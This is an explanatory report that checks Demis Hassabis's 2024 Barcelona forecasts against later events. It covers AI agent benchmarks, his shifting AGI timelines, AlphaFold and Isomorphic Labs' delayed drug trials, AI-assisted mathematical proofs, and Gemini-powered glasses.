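Since 2024, developers have worked on the missing abilities mainly by building AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. METR has measured their progress on software tasks. GPT-5, which it tested in August 2025, had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were no longer reliable with its existing tasks.

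These figures are the time a person would need, and the agents usually work several times faster. METR compares them with skilled newcomers, such as freelance contractors, who take longer than employees who already know the project. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Agents do worse when a task is messy, and much worse when people judge the result as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

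Planning is only part of what makes long tasks difficult. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave the models a list of words, each with a number attached, and told them at every turn which word's number to look up and add to a running total. In this experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but within 15 turns even the best was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time.

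Part of the explanation is that the compounding in the ten-step example also magnifies small gains in accuracy. If mistakes are independent and any one of them makes the task fail, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. Scores on a short benchmark would barely change.

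But the mistakes weren't independent. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason before answering were less affected, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. That improvement came from a new method as well as from size, which supports Hassabis's point in Barcelona that innovations are needed.

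Models still struggle with long chains of steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether they can write code for 3D worlds in which one event causes the next. In one part of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was only about a fifth of its score on short chains. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so for a task like this, the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

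Agents have progressed most in using tools, and a good deal in planning when the goal is clear. By Hassabis's account, memory has improved least. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, "has not been cracked yet". He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the limited text a model can consider at once. This gap matters more if models are measured against the brain, because people learn on the job, and a model that can't do so has to rely on notes even if its tools are good.

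By May, Hassabis was calling agents a "practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). By then he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical approach.

### When Hassabis expected AGI

The press reports don't mention Hassabis giving a date for AGI on stage in Barcelona, and only the GSMA's recording could confirm whether he did. His forecasts on other occasions are easier to compare as calendar years, because "five years" means a later date each time he says it.

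| When he spoke | His forecast | Implied arrival | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade" | About 2026 to 2033 | Bove |
| Before 2026, for a long time | At least five to ten years | 2030 to 2035, counting from 2025 | 程 |
| Early 2026 | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 | 程 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | Four years, or even sooner | By May 2030 | Axios |
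| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, or a year either side | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 澎湃新闻 |

At the start of 2026, Hassabis moved the late end of his predicted range for AGI from 2035 to 2031. He made a smaller change between June, when his estimate was "three to five years", and October. Even after accounting for the four months that had passed, the early end of his range moved about eight months earlier and the late end about twenty. He told The Wall Street Journal in October that AGI was coming soon and that he kept bringing his estimate closer.

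The October forecast is more consistent with Hassabis's earlier ones than the headlines suggest. It falls within the margin of error he allowed in June and near the middle of the range he gave in 2023, though that range was so wide that a later forecast was unlikely to fall outside it. Anyone who remembered only "just a few years" would have expected AGI by about now, but Hassabis still puts it at least two years away.

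His definition has also become more demanding. In Barcelona he described AGI as a system that could do "almost any" human cognitive task, but by October 2026 he was describing one with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists the Einstein test among his ways of assessing it. His predicted date would presumably be even earlier under the looser definition.

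A shorter forecast from Hassabis is weak evidence that AGI is close. He sees unreleased models and knows what Google plans to build, but he is Alphabet's chief scientist, and the company benefits when people believe its research is near its goal. His forecast also depends on computing power, which he described in April as the biggest bottleneck. METR's trend and Epoch's trials are better guides to what systems can do now, though neither provides a date for AGI.

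## Medicine, mathematics and devices: what has happened since

Hassabis's other forecasts in Barcelona are easier to judge than his dates for AGI, because people can check whether a drug is in human trials or a pair of glasses is on sale. In biology, he could also point to AlphaFold's success.

### AlphaFold and the billion years

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, and AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Hassabis explains in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that an average protein could in theory take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try one by one. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over 30 or 40 years. It learned enough from them about how proteins fold to predict a new structure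 within seconds.

Drug designers care about a protein's shape because many drugs work by attaching to the protein and blocking it or changing what it does. If they know the shape, they can look for a place on the surface where a molecule would fit.

Hassabis's "billion years" is the total labour of spending five years on each of 200 million proteins. A million biologists, roughly the number he said had used AlphaFold, would finish in 1,000 years. The figure also assumes that somebody would want to study every protein in a laboratory, although many are closely related. It leaves out the labour behind the 150,000 structures AlphaFold was trained on, which comes to 750,000 years at five years each.

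AlphaFold's predictions don't fully replace that labour either. Hassabis told Manyika that they were approximate but good enough for practical purposes. He also said that AlphaFold 2, which produced the 200 million structures, gave only a static snapshot of each protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how pairs of molecules interact.

Biologists find the predictions useful. More than 3 million researchers had used the free database by February 2026, according to Isomorphic Labs. But the company wrote that knowing structures "was not sufficient" for designing drugs by computer. Designers also need to know how tightly a molecule will bind, and AlphaFold 3 was less accurate on structures unlike those in its training data. Isomorphic built a new system, IsoDDE, to address both problems. In the company's hardest test, IsoDDE placed a small molecule correctly about half the time,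 compared with a quarter of the time for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

### Discovering a drug and testing it

Hassabis gave no date for his hope that drug discovery would shrink from ten years to months, so it can't strictly be proven wrong. In January 2025 he said Isomorphic was working on it, and the target had become "weeks or months", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025).

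Discovery ends with a promising molecule, which researchers test in the laboratory and in animals (preclinical work) before they try it on people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises the human trials using figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs pass. Phase 2 checks whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and about a third pass. Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in up to 3,000 patients, and 25% to 30% go on to the regulator. Multiplying these rates shows that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials reach the regulator. The three phases take at least about two years and can take more than six.

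An AI system that designed a perfect molecule overnight would therefore not shorten trials, although better molecules might fail less often. Hassabis's starting figure of ten years is also doubtful. All the research and development for a drug can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*), so his ten years may already include some of the testing. If it does, cutting it to months is impossible with trials in their present form.

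There is little public evidence that discovery has become this fast. Hassabis said in November 2026 that Isomorphic's system was producing molecules with "unprecedented precision and speed", but the Isomorphic Labs (2026) announcement contains no figures for either.

### Isomorphic's first trial

In January 2024, a month before the talk, Isomorphic agreed to design drugs for Eli Lilly for $45 million up front and for Novartis for $37.5 million. AI Business mentioned these deals immediately before paraphrasing Hassabis as saying that AI-designed drugs would "hit clinics" in the next couple of years, so he was probably thinking, at least in part, of Isomorphic's own drugs. On that reading, the forecast was for Isomorphic's drugs to reach clinics by around February 2026.

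At Davos in January 2025, he set an earlier deadline, saying that Isomorphic would "hopefully have some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials" by the end of that year. "That's the plan," he added. In July, Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, said that the company was hiring for its first trials and "getting very close" (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*).

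No trial had begun by the end of 2025. Back at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he now expected the first trials by the end of that year, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In May he said that he "misspoke" about 2025 and had meant preclinical trials, which the company had begun, according to Quartz (2026). This explanation is hard to reconcile with Murdoch's interview, because preclinical work doesn't involve people and Murdoch described the next milestone as "starting to put these things into human beings".

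On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic announced that it had raised another $5 billion. It reported "positive preclinical results" for its cancer and immunology drugs, "setting the stage for clinical entry". It had not yet moved any drug into clinical trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026), and did not say in the announcement which drug would go first or when. A week later the drug company Merck also began working with Isomorphic, which had yet to test a drug in people, according to WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026).

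By then Isomorphic was nine months late by AI Business's version of the forecast and almost eleven months late by the Davos one. It had about five weeks left to meet its revised target. Investors don't seem to mind the delay. According to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026), they have given the company the two largest sums raised in biotechnology this year. They may have seen unpublished laboratory results, but even good results would leave most of the risk ahead, since most drugs that enter trials fail.

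### Other companies' drugs

Hassabis's forecast had already come true when he made it if he meant only that some company's AI-designed drugs would enter trials. Insilico Medicine had started a Phase 2 trial of its lung drug, rentosertib, in 2023. But the FDA had not fully approved any such drug by the autumn of 2026, so he was wrong if he meant that doctors would be prescribing them. Some are close to approval. The table shows three of the most advanced and one that failed, with details from AIAIAI.FYI and, for the failure, Bilodeau.

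| Drug and developer | Condition | What AI did | Progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, then Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds, alongside physics simulations | Passed Phase 3; FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Scarring of the lungs | Found the target protein and designed the molecule | In Phase 3; main results due around October 2029 |
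| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | In Phase 3; main results due in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Identified the candidate | Failed to get past an early trial |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results. In two large trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. But the case for calling it an AI drug is weak. Researchers already knew about the protein it acts on, and Nimbus found the drug by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. The company's head of research said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

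There is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. A company may use the label even if AI only chose the protein to attack, only designed the molecule or only predicted how the molecule would behave. The label fits rentosertib much better, since generative AI identified its target and designed the molecule, but there is much less evidence that the drug works. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. Insilico is now testing the drug for a year on about 320 patients. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in 2027, some people will say that AI-designed drugs have arrived, which will be true only under some definitions.

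Few AI drugs have reached trials. They have tended to do better than traditional drugs in Phase 1, Bilodeau writes, but the advantage may not last. A plausible reason is that Phase 1 mostly tests safety, which depends heavily on the molecule's design. In later phases, a well-designed molecule can still fail because blocking its target does little for the disease, and researchers can't easily predict that from a protein's shape.

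### Proving conjectures and making them

Hassabis expected AI to help solve big problems in mathematics, but he thought people would still have to choose the problems. "Maybe in a decade-plus time", he said, AI systems would start "formulating their own conjectures", or statements believed to be true but not yet proved (full quotation in Chiang). He was speaking in 2024, so the forecast can't prove too optimistic before 2034, but it will prove too cautious if AI systems start doing this sooner.

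On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

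According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Hassabis described something similar on stage, a human expert using AI to go further, but here the AI contributed one of the key ideas.

People had also posed the problems behind the year's other results. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In December Google DeepMind proved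 one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about objects in number theory called class groups. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the AI agents that did the work, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

Early in 2026 Hassabis told Manyika that coming up with a "beautiful or meaningful conjecture" was much more difficult than solving a hard problem. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove later that year.

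Hassabis's rules for choosing research problems help explain why proofs came first. He looks for a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Protein folding met all three conditions, and so does proving a theorem in Lean, because the checker either accepts or rejects a proof. No program can check whether a new conjecture is beautiful or will still matter to mathematicians in fifty years.

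Taken literally, though, his forecast was already out of date when he made it. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that produced conjectures about graphs, and mathematicians later proved some of them. In 2021 researchers in Israel published the Ramanujan Machine, which conjectures formulas for constants such as π. DeepMind itself reported that year that machine learning had pointed mathematicians to an unexpected connection between two ways of describing knots, which they turned into a conjecture and then a theorem. In each case people had chosen the kind of statement or pattern to look for. Hassabis presumably meant a system that finds an important question by itself, and in that sense his forecast is still open.

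Hassabis's forecast in Barcelona no longer fits well with his other predictions. He told Manyika that people would supply the hypotheses "for the next decade or so", but also that a system must be able to produce useful new conjectures to count as AGI. By October he expected AGI within two to three years. If he is right about that, the Barcelona forecast was at least four years too cautious.

Hassabis also suggested on stage that people might one day ask such a system to explain its work, as they would "a top human scientist". The Riemann proof suggests this may be difficult. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true but have no explanation they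 can follow, though someone may still find a shorter proof.

Hassabis said he dreamed of "one day" discovering a room-temperature superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance and needs no cooling. He thought one might exist among the materials chemists have not yet tried, but this was a hope and should not count as a forecast. By his own rules, the problem is harder than protein folding. The space of possible materials is huge and the objective is clear, but there is no confirmed example that works at room temperature and normal pressure for a model to learn from.

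### Phones and glasses

Hassabis asked whether the phone would still be "the perfect form factor" in five or more years. "Maybe we need glasses," he said, so that an AI assistant could see what its user saw. The suggestion was cautious, since Meta already sold Ray-Ban glasses with a camera and a voice assistant.

Google took longer to bring glasses to market. In March 2026, two years after the talk, it was still demonstrating prototypes at the same congress (Shroff, 2026, *Learn about our Android and Google AI updates at MWC Barcelona*). On 12 November, Samsung opened pre-orders for glasses that run Gemini, in 30 styles (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear glasses go on pre-order today in Korea and US*). They start at $395 and ship in the United States and South Korea on 10 December (Gizchina, 2026, *Samsung Gemini Glasses Ship Dec 10 From $395*).

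The glasses do roughly what Hassabis had in mind. They have a camera, speakers and a battery that lasts up to nine hours, and the wearer can ask Gemini for directions or a spoken translation, according to Warby Parker's page *Intelligent Eyewear Glasses & Sunglasses*. Warby Parker and Gentle Monster each designed some of the frames. Gentle Monster's styles sold out within hours, while Warby Parker's remained available, according to Matei (2026), in *Half of Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear lineup sold out within hours*. This is weak evidence of demand, because a small first batch can also sell out quickly.

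Hassabis was right that Google would want to put its assistant in glasses, but it is not yet clear whether glasses will replace the phone. Samsung's glasses pair with an iPhone or an Android phone, so for now they give people another reason to carry one. Hassabis said five or more years, so February 2029 isn't a firm deadline. Large numbers of people wearing the glasses and leaving their phones at home would be better evidence than sales.
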